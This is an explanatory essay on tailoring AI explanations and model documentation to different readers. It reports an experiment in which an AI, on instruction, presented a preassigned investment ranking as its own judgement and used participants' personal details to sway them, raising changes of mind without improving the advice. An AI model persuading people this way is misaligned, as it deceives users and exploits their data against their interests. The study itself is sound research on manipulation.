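A system can use information about a reader to inform that person or to win them over. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. They gave the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement.

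For half of the participants, the AI linked its arguments to their lives, using details such as their job, age, income and values. It matched its manner of speaking to the participant's personality for half of those who received these links and half of those who didn't. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

The share of people who changed their ranking was 35.0% without the personal details and 59.2% with them. With the details, people's rankings also moved closer to the AI's. Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect.

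The personal details made the AI's advice harder to resist but couldn't have made it better, because the AI's ranking didn't depend on the participant's circumstances. Someone's circumstances can be a good reason to choose a different investment. For example, a person near retirement may want less risk than a person of 25.

Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence and other qualities did not detectably change. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores would miss the effect. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment experience appeared to be more easily swayed. Designers would also be most inclined to simplify and personalise advice for these people.

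Rahman and colleagues recommend making an AI's aims and its use of personal information visible, and measuring changes in people's decisions as well as their ratings. Visibility alone may not be enough, because these participants had noticed the personalisation. A stricter rule would let a system use a person's circumstances to choose which facts to present, or to change the recommendation itself, but not to make an already chosen recommendation sound more appealing. None of these experiments tests that rule.

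### Comparison, omission and a common record

Tailored reports are harder to compare. If one developer reports legal risks to investors and another reports energy costs, investors can't tell which company is in the better position. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to choose an audience first, but they also ask for standard topics, uniform methods and a regular schedule. These aims conflict unless companies that address the same audience agree on what to include.

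Selection also gives a company an excuse to leave out bad news. It could drop a classifier's poor results for one racial group from its report to investors by arguing that investors care about revenue. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a safeguard from financial reporting, where companies must disclose all material information. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. The poor results would probably be material, since they could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But the company first judges what is material, and the rule protects only the report's intended readers.

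Selecting information for the reader can hide a fault in the model, even when the selection is well meant. If a model judged reviews partly by the reviewer's name, people would probably mark names as irrelevant, and software like Lai and colleagues' would then play them down in the explanation. The explanation would look sensible to the reader, but an auditor would need to see that the model had used the name.

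Using the same records for all readers can address much of this objection. Evaluation Cards shows the same records in two displays, one for research and one that summarises results for regulators and other non-specialists. When a test's settings are missing, the research display lists the missing fields, while the summary shows a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also includes what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. It appears by default, and any reader can switch to the details.

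Every model's record has the same fields, so readers of either display can compare models. A journalist who doubts the summary can look up the evidence behind it, which is impossible when a company writes two unconnected reports.

The choice of default still matters because many readers may never switch. Three organisations have published scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Someone choosing a model needs to know about that 14-point gap, not just that sources disagree. A common record also omits any results that a developer never published. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete record as proof of good testing, when it proves only that they filled in the fields.

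The interviewees generally reacted positively to Evaluation Cards, and one called the time saved "huge". This is evidence that people like having the information in one place. Reuel and colleagues plan further research with users but have not measured whether either display leads to better decisions.

### When tailoring is worth the cost

Invented figures can show how the conditions for tailoring fit together. Suppose a benefits office sends 10,000 refusal letters a year, and the standard letter describes the rules without naming the figure that decided the claim. A letter fitted to people considering an appeal would cost an extra £30,000 a year. The benefit is:

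net benefit = readers × share who decide better × value of a better decision − cost of the extra version

If a successful correction is worth £500 to a claimant, the new letter pays for itself once 60 people, or 0.6%, use it to correct a mistake. If claimants had no right of appeal, almost no one could use it this way. If a better decision were worth only £1, as it might be for someone generating a birthday poem, the letter would not cover its cost even if it helped every reader.

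Tailored information should be compared with the best single version for all readers. If naming the figure that decided the case would also help caseworkers, the office should put it in the standard letter and save the cost of a second letter.

| Condition | Tailoring matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Readers face different decisions | More | Inferred from interviews, surveys and the objectives that Suresh and colleagues list |
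| The reader can act on the information | More | Inferred. Liao and Vaughan cite findings that information without control frustrates users |
| The uniform version is too technical | More | Inferred from complaints by designers and analysts without training in machine learning |
| The uniform version omits or buries the deciding fact | More | Partly tested. Lai and colleagues improved decisions by selecting relevant words, but one selection might serve everyone |
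| The stakes are low | Less | Inferred from the costs |
| One fact or format serves everyone | Less | Tested for formats by Silva and colleagues, in a small experiment with a null result |
| Lack of time is the obstacle | Less | Inferred from what people said in experiments and interviews |

The NASA researchers who ran short of time with PaperTrail would have benefited from a version fitted to their goals only if it was also quicker to check. Someone with ten minutes to read a 200-page system card would gain a lot from any good two-page summary, and it would probably matter less whether that summary was written for regulators or for buyers.

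None of the experiments described here took groups with different decisions to make and tested each group with both its own version and one written for another group. The benefits office could do this by writing a letter for claimants and a note for caseworkers, then giving half of each group the other group's text. If claimants found just as many mistakes with the caseworkers' note as with their own letter, the office could send the note to everyone and spend the £30,000 on handling appeals.
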